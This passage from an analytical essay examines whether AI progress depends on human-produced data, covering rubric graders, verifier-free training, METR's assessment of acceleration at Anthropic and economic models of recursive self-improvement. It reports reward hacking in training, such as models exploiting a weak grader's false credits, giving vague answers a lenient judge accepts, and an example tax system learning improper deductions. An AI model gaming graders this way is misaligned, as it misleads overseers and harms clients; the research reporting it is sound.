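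In the main comparison, the relative gain over a plain mark was up to 31%. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain could have come from learning what it grades highly. On a multiple-choice science test, which is less open to this problem, the relative gain was up to 7%.

### What models learn from a weak grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, later measured this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained models on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as grader. At intervals, three leading models checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. A mark counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

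With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the share of wrong credits in medicine rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training score was still rising. Typically, the grader had wrongly given credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied the required point, or made a related point instead.

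A stronger grader did not remove the problem, because the criteria themselves were incomplete. The three judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the same answers without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by about one point, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing in advance every way it could go wrong.

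The judges in this experiment were also language models. They agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but that doesn't show that their overall preferences are right, and there is some reason to doubt those preferences for writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that ready-made model judges, and even machine-written rubrics, consistently undervalue expert human writing compared with fluent machine prose. Training a model on those scores would make it write worse.

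Another approach is to turn the task into a game with a known answer. In *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026), models perform a task such as writing or summarising, then vote on which player is a secret "spy". Because the spy's identity is known, a program can score the votes without judging the writing. Each writer scores higher when it attracts less suspicion. The score is exact, but it measures how well a model plays the game, and a model may be able to avoid suspicion without writing well.

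### Rewarding reasoning that leads to a known answer

If a developer already has a good answer to each question, no grader is necessary. The model writes out its reasoning, and the training program measures how probable that reasoning makes the known answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive this reward from the ordinary one. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning, $y^*$ the known answer, and $\pi(y \mid x,z)$ the probability that the model then gives answer $y$. A checker that awards 1 for the known answer and 0 for anything else gives an average reward of

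$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}[y=y^*] = \pi(y^* \mid x,z).$$

The program can read the right-hand side directly from the model instead of sampling many answers and checking each. If one line of reasoning about the garage makes the known answer 60% probable and another makes it 10% probable, the first gets six times the reward. This method, VeriFree, exactly matches a checker only when there is one correct wording, so its training data was limited to answers shorter than seven tokens.

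The score needs adjusting for longer answers, because a single unexpected synonym can lower it sharply. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first falls to 0.01, their product falls by 80%, but their average falls only from 0.55 to 0.54. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the average. It also subtracts the score that the answer gets without any reasoning, so that the model gets no reward for an answer that was already easy to guess. *NOVER* (2025) uses perplexity instead, and ranks several attempts at the same question against one another.

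| Method | Test | Before | After | Alternative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree, 8 billion parameters | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 59.8% | 67.2% | 65.9% with a model trained to check answers |
| RLPR, 7 billion | Average of seven reasoning tests | 40.9% | 53.6% | 52.6% with a rule-based checker |
| NOVER, 7 billion | Average of seven tests, including stories and translation | 31.1% | 47.3% | 38.9% imitating the answers |

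Developers can evidently do without a checker on many questions, but most of these tests have short, settled answers, even in law or medicine. VeriFree raised the score on law questions from 31.4% to 37.3%, compared with 75.0% to 85.3% in mathematics. NOVER comes closer to open-ended work, and it doubled the model's score for writing stories to 50.8%. But Alibaba's ordinary fine-tuned version of the same model scored 67.7% on the stories and averaged 46.4% across the seven tests, so the new method may mostly have brought out ability the model already had.

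NOVER's reward also failed in some early runs, where the reasoning either grew into long strings of garbled text or shrank to a keyword. Regularly updating the copy of the model that measured the probabilities and rewarding shorter reasoning fixed this. Training on another model's verdicts was less accurate than NOVER, which reached 36.6% on one set of questions. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as a lenient judge, accuracy on those questions fell from 20.7% to 3.8%, because the model learned to give vague outlines that the judge accepted. Training with a specially trained checker reached 30.0%, but the model sometimes left a calculation unfinished, and the checker completed it and gave the model credit.

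All three methods replace the checker but still need a known answer. They depend on people less than premise 4 describes, because an answer takes less work to write than a full explanation and many questions with answers already exist. The answer can also come from something other than a person's opinion. If the tax authority rejects a deduction and explains why, that decision can serve as the known answer.

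### Whether practice on checkable work carries over

Developers would have less need for these substitutes if training on mathematics and code also improved everything else. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies were trained on questions with checkable answers. Others were trained on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model trained on people's preferences scoring their responses.

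| Training | School mathematics | Programming | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with an automatic checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Questions in many subjects, with a model checking the answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Chat requests, with the reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a fixed rival's, after correcting for length. Training on mathematics raised this score about 45% as much as training on chat did. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3%, so more checkable training did not close the gap. By contrast, the reward model's results rose from 34.8% with 1,000 chat requests to 61.2% with 5,000.

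So skill does carry over, but it adds much less than human preferences do. How much less is uncertain, because the judge was a language model and may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. When Yin and colleagues had a second judge compare the answers, the scores dropped to 8.9% for training on mathematics and 21.9% for training on chat, though the order stayed the same. Chat training also improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. That suggests these short runs mainly taught a raw pretrained model to use what it had already learned, so they provide little evidence about whether years of practice on proofs would make a system better at advising clients.

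Other evidence is mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models that did well at mathematics and found that only some had carried their gains over to other tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that a much more capable model, Kimi K2.7 Code, improved by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on six outside tests after practice on 1,700 tasks built by experts. It finished 5 of 20 very long programming projects, up from 1. But all six tests involved programming, so this shows transfer only from one kind of checkable work to another.

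Liu and colleagues warn that training only on what is easy to verify produces "jagged intelligence", strong in some areas and weak in others. Yin and colleagues' results fit that description, although the weak areas improved too.

### Freelance projects that people judge

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea than small experiments can of how far the leading companies have got by combining all these methods. It contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, mostly from freelancers who had done them for clients. The typical project had taken a person 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and it succeeds if people judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

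Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed criteria for each project but abandoned them because work could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They found that automated graders couldn't yet assess such work. The human evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An increase from 2.5% to 41.3% means going from about 6 successes to about 95 on the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues kept private for testing.

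This rise suggests that progress need not be slow where no program can grade the work. It is weaker evidence that AI can improve without people, because developers bought record amounts of expert judgement over the same period. Some of the gain may also have come from the checkable parts of a project, such as whether a file opens or a building plan matches the measurements in the brief.

The index leaves out much of the work for which the dependence argument is most plausible. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with other people and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. The index's projects also stay the same from year to year, so a rising score doesn't show that agents can keep up with a changing trade.

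### Diagnoses that doctors had already made

Medical researchers also can't measure everything they would like to know. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

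The study is good evidence that a system can outperform people at a task that requires judgement and has no simple rule for finding the answer. But the test cases came from human clinical records. Doctors had already examined the patients, chosen the tests and recorded what was wrong, so the researchers knew what each test would show and which diagnosis to count as correct.

A hospital that relied on AI would keep producing records, including scans, laboratory results and deaths. These could supply answers without any doctor's opinion, as the trial argument requires. But the AI system would also decide which tests to order. If it wrongly judges a condition harmless and orders nothing further, the record may contain only its mistake, and a later model could learn that mistake as the correct answer. To prevent this, somebody would have to follow up a random sample of patients, regardless of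 what the system had concluded.

### When the result takes six months

In the simulated cases, test results came back at once. With real patients they can take a long time, and waiting limits learning by trial even when the result is clear. Suppose each check lets a system remove 1% of its remaining errors before it tries again. It would then need 69 checks to halve its errors.

| Time for one check | Checks in a year, one after another | Time to halve the errors |
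|---|---|---|
| One second | 31.5 million | 69 seconds |
| One day | 365 | 69 days |
| Six months | 2 | 34.5 years |

Running checks in parallel helps only partly. A system could make a thousand attempts at once and learn more from each round, perhaps removing 20% of its errors per round instead of 1%. It would then need about three rounds, or a year and a half, to halve its errors. But it can't use the result of one attempt to improve another that is already under way. The self-play prover of Bailey and colleagues went through 200 rounds, which would take a century at two rounds a year.

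Scientists already report something like this. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. These are scientists' own impressions, but one would expect the backlog to grow in a laboratory that gets more ideas and no more equipment.

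Such a slowdown would not confirm the dependence argument, because the laboratory is short of experiments rather than human writing, and more writing would not make cells grow faster. More people or robots to run experiments might help. Better judgement about which ideas to test would also help, but models don't yet provide that reliably. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a test in which twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated. The models consistently overestimated how sound the proposals were.

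Robots face shorter delays, but they can't practise faster than objects move. If picking up a part takes ten seconds, one robot can try at most 8,640 times a day, and someone or something must put the part back each time. The survey by Chen and colleagues includes a project that uses video of people to build a model of how scenes change. The question is whether a robot can use this model to practise and learn from failure. If that works, the robot needs fewer physical trials, but only because it has human recordings to learn from. It would also learn any errors in the model, and would need real trials to find them.

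A fast predictor of a slow result is useful in other work too. An AI system that does tax work could learn to predict the tax authority's decisions and practise against its own predictions while it waits for real ones. But like any grader, the predictor makes mistakes, and the longer the system trains between real decisions, the more opportunity it has to learn them.

### New rules and old habits

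Delay does more harm when the world changes, because a lesson is useful only until the rule it concerns changes. If rules last for a time $T$ and results take a time $d$ to arrive, a system gets about $T/d$ rounds of feedback on each version of a rule. A coding agent that tests its code in a minute gets over half a million rounds on a software library that changes once a year. An AI system that does tax work gets about two rounds on a deduction that changes every five years, if the tax authority takes two years to decide a case. If decisions take longer than the rule lasts, every lesson arrives too late for that rule, though some may still apply to the next.

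AI models can learn some things from documents instead of results. A model that finished training last year can still read this year's tax statute or the manual for a new software library if someone gives it the text or a search tool. This covers a lot of what changes in the world, and no human tax preparer or programmer has to explain it first. The model can then check its code by running it and reading the error messages, but it has no quick way to find out what the statute will mean in practice.

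Reading also helps training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. An experiment in *NOVER* illustrates this limit. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about a conversation. Some were about what a person thought of something the others had discussed while that person was out of the room, and the right response was to say that the question had no answer. The model scored 19.3% with step-by-step reasoning alone, 23.4% after training with *NOVER*, and 29.7% after imitating correct responses. According to the paper, the model had rarely seen refusals in pretraining, so it hardly ever produced one that training could reward.

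A model trained before a tax reform could be in the same position. Given the text of the statute, it might apply the new rule correctly often enough for training to reinforce those successes. So a developer may need only the official text to start the learning, rather than thousands of new human examples.

The old answers are a more difficult problem because known answers that predate the reform would pull the model back towards the old law, as an outdated grading model would. A model with both versions of the statute could find many of these answers for developers to remove, at least where the change is explicit. They would be harder to find where a court has reinterpreted a sentence whose wording stayed the same.

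### Learning on the job

A system that learns from its own work could improve before its developer trains a successor. Almost a third of the papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues concern improvement during use. Some systems only revise their current answer and keep nothing afterwards. Others adjust the model's parameters for a session, or save notes, tools and instructions for later jobs.

Notes suit a changing field because people can easily edit them. If a tax system writes down that the authority rejected a garage because it had no heating, a person can read the note, correct it, and delete it when the rule changes. By contrast, it is hard to remove a single fact from a model's parameters. In one project the survey describes, notes on earlier failures sped up work on open-ended tasks but could also keep a capable agent from trying new approaches.

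AI systems learn very little from experience without results. In the Mirror Loop experiment, also in the survey, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times with no outside information. Their changes shrank by 55% over the ten rounds and were mostly rewording. A single outside check in the third round got the answers developing again. This is encouraging for the trial argument because it suggests that outside checks can be rare and still be useful. But the experiment measured how much the answers changed, not how much they improved.

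### Tax preparation without human preparers

If the legislature rewrote the deduction for working at home and no human preparers were left to interpret it, a system could still learn the rates, limits, dates and forms from the statute alone. It could also practice on invented clients, using a program to calculate what each owes once the facts are settled. The trial argument probably already holds for this part of the job.

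The converted garage is different if the statute says only that a room must be "suitable" for work. The system can list plausible readings, but it can't tell from the text which one the authority will adopt. It has to learn that from the authority's decisions. If it prepares a million returns a year, one in a hundred involves a garage and the authority examines a tenth of those, it receives a thousand decisions on garages, more than any human preparer would see in a career. Each decision that came with the authority's reasons could serve as a known answer for the likelihood methods. The first decisions would arrive late, and until then clients would get guesses, as they did from human preparers.

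A developer would have to choose the reward carefully. Suppose an improper deduction saves a client \$1,000 in tax, the authority examines one such return in ten, and a client who is caught must pay the tax plus a \$200 penalty. The average gain from claiming improperly is then

$$0.9 \times 1000 - 0.1 \times 200 = 880$$

dollars. A system rewarded for its clients' savings would learn to make the claim every time. Training only on examined returns would remove this incentive, but the authority usually examines returns that look suspicious, so the system would learn little about mistakes that look ordinary. A random sample of examinations would fix that, and it would take the authority's staff, or somebody's, to carry them out.

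The system would also need the client, who knows whether there is still a car in the garage and how much risk of a dispute she will accept. It would need officials and judges too, because whether a garage is "suitable" depends on what people with legal authority decide, and a more capable model couldn't settle that by itself. Those people would still be there after preparers were replaced, and a few thousand of their decisions might substitute for much of what preparers used to publish.

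That supply would become less trustworthy if the authority automated its examinations too. Two systems trained on much the same material could misread the statute in the same way, and every return based on that misreading would pass. The error might be discovered only when a taxpayer who had lost money appealed to a human judge.

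## What measurements, models and forecasts say about the pace

Measurements from inside AI companies show progress speeding up in 2026, mostly on tasks with clear answers. If the loss of human work were already holding AI back across the board, progress should be slowing instead. AI's help with research probably caused a good part of the speed-up. An economic model from September 2026 shows how strong AI's contribution would have to be for the speed-up to sustain itself, and how a shortage of data could weaken that contribution.

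### What AI companies report about their own research

The most detailed public figures are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their value.

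Kwa (2026) examines what producing eight times as much code means for research. He argues that if each line is worth as much as before, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of research. In one common model, if coding counts for a third of research and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of $8^{1/3} = 2$. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, disagree with him.

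In a March 2026 poll, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams gave a higher figure. Their median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, the claim would mean Anthropic gained as much from AI as it would if every technical employee did all their work four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. The post calls this very unlikely. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and because people are bad at estimating such gains.

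Tests of research skill are better evidence on the two arguments than counts of code. In one test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model without failing any correctness checks, and a program does all the scoring. The average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

In another test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, which cost about \$18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

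Judgement about what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would do instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion over what the researcher had done. It did so 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The three tests' scales aren't directly comparable, but Claude's lead over people is clearest on the task with an exact automatic checker, as we would expect if the trial argument is right.

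OpenAI has published less. When it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.1% to 10%, or from 0.01% to 1%. The figure measures OpenAI's use of AI for research, not how much more research it gets done.

### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic reports that time horizons have been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, which raises yearly growth from about 3.3-fold to 8-fold. In its examples, Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, a model a year later managed tasks of an hour and a half, and one a year after that managed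 12-hour tasks. The faster trend had already started by 2025, and these three models don't show progress speeding up further over the next year. The horizon grew about 22-fold from 2024 to 2025 and 8-fold from 2025 to 2026.

Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best explanation for all three was the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. These models brought a one-off jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This supports the trial argument, because progress sped up when developers began to rely on attempts and checks.

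The faster pace might not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of developers' computing. A company can quickly multiply the computing it uses for reinforcement learning by ten when the amount is small, but not when it already takes up half the company's computers.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

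METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the only detailed outside study of how fast a leading company is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the study. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

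METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It then compared growth in scores since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main calculation for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
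| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The apparent trend also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and no change in the trend. The scores of unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

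Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That is the redacted material most relevant to the dependence argument, and without it readers can't tell whether METR considered a shortage of human data or, if it did, what it found. In the public description of its access, METR mentions data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing, but not Anthropic's purchases of human work.

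Even a complete analysis would settle little about displacement, because a year is short compared with the time a profession takes to lose its experts, and developers were buying record amounts of expert work during the period METR studied. The result shows that progress can speed up while the supply of paid human data grows, but not what would happen if that supply shrank.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

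METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, a figure it calls substantially uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other factors for 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI working by itself on the most important parts of model training was not the cause either. It could not yet make highly significant contributions there without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

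Companies use computing for experiments as well as for training the models they release. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong reason to give them more computers. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$\text{labour}^{0.55}\times\text{computing}^{0.45}.$$

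Doubling both labour and computing doubles progress, but doubling labour alone, whether it comes from people or AI, raises progress by only 46%. Tadepalli counts the extra computing separately, which brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit, since one could also credit AI with the computing if its help made the extra experiments worth running. Neither published estimate includes a separate share for human data.

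The cause also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when two conditions are both met: capabilities progress twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible reason. Cotra, who works at METR but not on METR's assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had passed its early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

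### When a feedback loop speeds up by itself

A doubling of pace does not show that progress would continue to accelerate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what else self-sustaining acceleration would require. They use the term for growth in AI capability that speeds up even when outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute, do not grow.

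Their basic model contains a loop:

1. Researchers and AI systems find better algorithms.
2. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute.
3. The more capable model helps to find further improvements.

Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach a given capability with half the training compute. It has risen about 700-fold since 2019 by one measure, the training needed to match the language model GPT-2. Let $\dot A$ be the improvement found per year and $C$ the model's capability. Acceleration sustains itself if

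$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1 .$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity in its subscript when the second rises by 1%. The first term, the direct effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones, is usually well below one because researchers find the easy improvements first. The product represents the feedback loop through AI. It multiplies the gain in capability from better algorithms by the gain in discoveries from more capability.

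The threshold is one because the growth rate is $\dot A/A$. If a 1% rise in $A$ raises $\dot A$ by more than 1%, the growth rate goes up, and the next 1% comes sooner.

A small difference can have a large effect, as this invented example shows. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5 and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%. If 1% better algorithms raise capability by 0.5%, the total is $0.5 + 0.8\times0.5 = 0.9$. If they raise it by 0.75%, the total is $0.5 + 0.8\times0.75 = 1.1$. In both cases the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

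| | Total of 0.9 | Total of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Third doubling | 14 months | 10 months |
| Tenth doubling | 22 months | 6 months |
| First 20 doublings together | 42 years | 11 years |

In the right-hand column, any number of doublings would fit into about 15 years, which can't happen in practice. In the left-hand column, progress slows but never stops. After two or three doublings, someone with noisy benchmark scores could easily confuse the two patterns.

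The elasticities also change over time, so a loop above one may not stay there. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total computing by 45%. Another tenfold improvement cuts the remainder by only 8%, because the other process now uses nearly all of it. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing its architecture.

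Computing power could also limit the loop. Some algorithms only help large models, so a company that stopped adding computers might find more such algorithms but be unable to use them. Experiments also need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model.

### Where data enters the loop

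In the model, data is an input to capability. If an improved algorithm needs more or better data to have its full effect, a shortage lowers $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, the gain in capability from better algorithms. The two columns above differ only in this value. A shortage of data could therefore turn a loop that speeds up into one that slows down, even if AI research itself went as well as before.

Cunningham and colleagues cite opposite views on whether this will happen. Ho and others argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more from the same data each year. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of web pages and examples that developers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering was probably a one-time gain, but that data for later training could be easier to expand, partly because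 AI systems could help design practice environments.

Data also enters through a longer loop. More capable AI raises output, output produces or pays for data, and the data makes AI more capable. With this loop included, the condition becomes, in shortened form,

$$\frac{\text{loop through AI}}{1-\text{direct effect}}+\text{loop through data}+\text{loops that buy computing}>1 .$$

The first term, for better algorithms, is the earlier condition rearranged, so it exceeds one when that condition is met. The strength of the loop through data is the percentage gain in output from 1% more capability, multiplied by the percentage gain in capability from 1% more data. Output can mean the whole economy's output or one company's revenue.

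The formula assumes that new data grows in step with output, much as Farboodi and colleagues do, so it leaves out the dependence argument's claim that automation reduces the supply of data. Suppose better algorithms contribute 0.8, computing 0.1 and data 0.15, for a total of 1.05. If displacement cut the flow of new data until the stock practically stopped growing, data would contribute nothing and the total would fall to 0.9. The data term could become negative only if old data also lost its value, as it does in a trade whose rules keep changing.

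The dependence argument can hold even if data isn't the largest influence on progress. Data determines whether the acceleration sustains itself if the other feedback loops add up to slightly less than one. But if they add up to much more than one, losing human data delays progress without changing its direction.

### Nine per cent observed, fifteen needed

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how close AI research is to the threshold. They leave out the economic loops, which they expect to be slower, and write the rest as a product of three measurable quantities:

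$$\text{return to research}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1 .$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. The term $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is set at 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and ECI scores. At that value, tripling the compute adds about 7 points. The remaining term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. It has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

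Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they start from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model of that time. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was

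$$4^{1/16}-1\approx 9\%$$

per point. That is well below 15%, although the fourfold figure is probably too high. With the range of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers gave in a METR survey, the gain would be only 2% to 4% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and other plausible inputs change the threshold substantially. The last three rows of this table repeat their calculation with one change each.

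| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| The paper's values | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate the paper cites | 7% |
| Research inputs grow fivefold a year because companies use far more AI | 23% |
| Half of algorithmic progress really comes from data that people supply | 31% |

If the second row and the fourfold figure are both correct, AI research is already past the threshold. The last row is a moderate form of Millidge's argument. The usual estimate of algorithmic progress includes all improvement that computing can't explain, so it counts gains from better data as gains from research. If much of that data came from people and the supply stopped growing, AI would have to raise research productivity far more to keep the loop going. Companies could narrow this range by publishing what they spend on data, as the paper requests.

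The 9% is also an average. If productivity rose by only 30% over the first ten points, then reached four times its original level over the last six, the recent gain would be about 20% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

This calibration may seem to conflict with the doubling that METR measured two months later, but the two are compatible. Companies keep adding staff and computers, and a loop below one amplifies whatever growth those inputs produce. If the product of the three quantities is $s$ and outside inputs grow at a steady rate, it follows from the paper's equations that capabilities eventually improve

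$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as fast as they would without AI's help. At 9% per point, $s$ is about 0.56, and the pace settles at 2.3 times the original one. METR's whole range, from 1.3 to 3 times, corresponds to values of $s$ between 0.23 and 0.67. An accelerating loop would also pass through a doubling on its way up, so METR's result can't show which kind of loop Anthropic has.

### Narrow capabilities and broad ones

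The calculations so far treat capability as a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues also divide it into narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones contribute to the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. A company could therefore have AI that improves its own training ever faster but gets little better at tax advice.

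Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much of each algorithmic improvement reaches them, and whether that share falls. In the paper's formula, the change in this share is added to the strength of the loop:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A}+\frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A}>1 .$$

$C_1$ stands for narrow capability and $C_2$ for broad capability. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.1, so that algorithmic progress accelerates, but the last term is $-0.2$, which brings the total to 0.9. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 7%, while the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 7%.

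Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lack of data could cause such a negative term. Existing methods might be enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, because a computer can measure the result, but not at practical work where data is scarce. The trial argument would then be right about AI research, and the dependence argument could be right about much paid work.

They regard the division as a simplification. Mathematics and most programming would probably belong with the narrow capabilities, since their results are easy to check. Progress in narrow capabilities could also improve the others. For instance, if an AI researcher discovered a method that lets models learn from very few examples, work for which little data exists would benefit most.

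Existing measurements mostly cover narrow capabilities. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR is uncertain how it relates to ability in the wider world. Narrow and broad ability can differ widely even within programming. According to a March 2026 result in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest that broad capabilities have improved quickly too, at least on self-contained projects.

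### What each argument predicts

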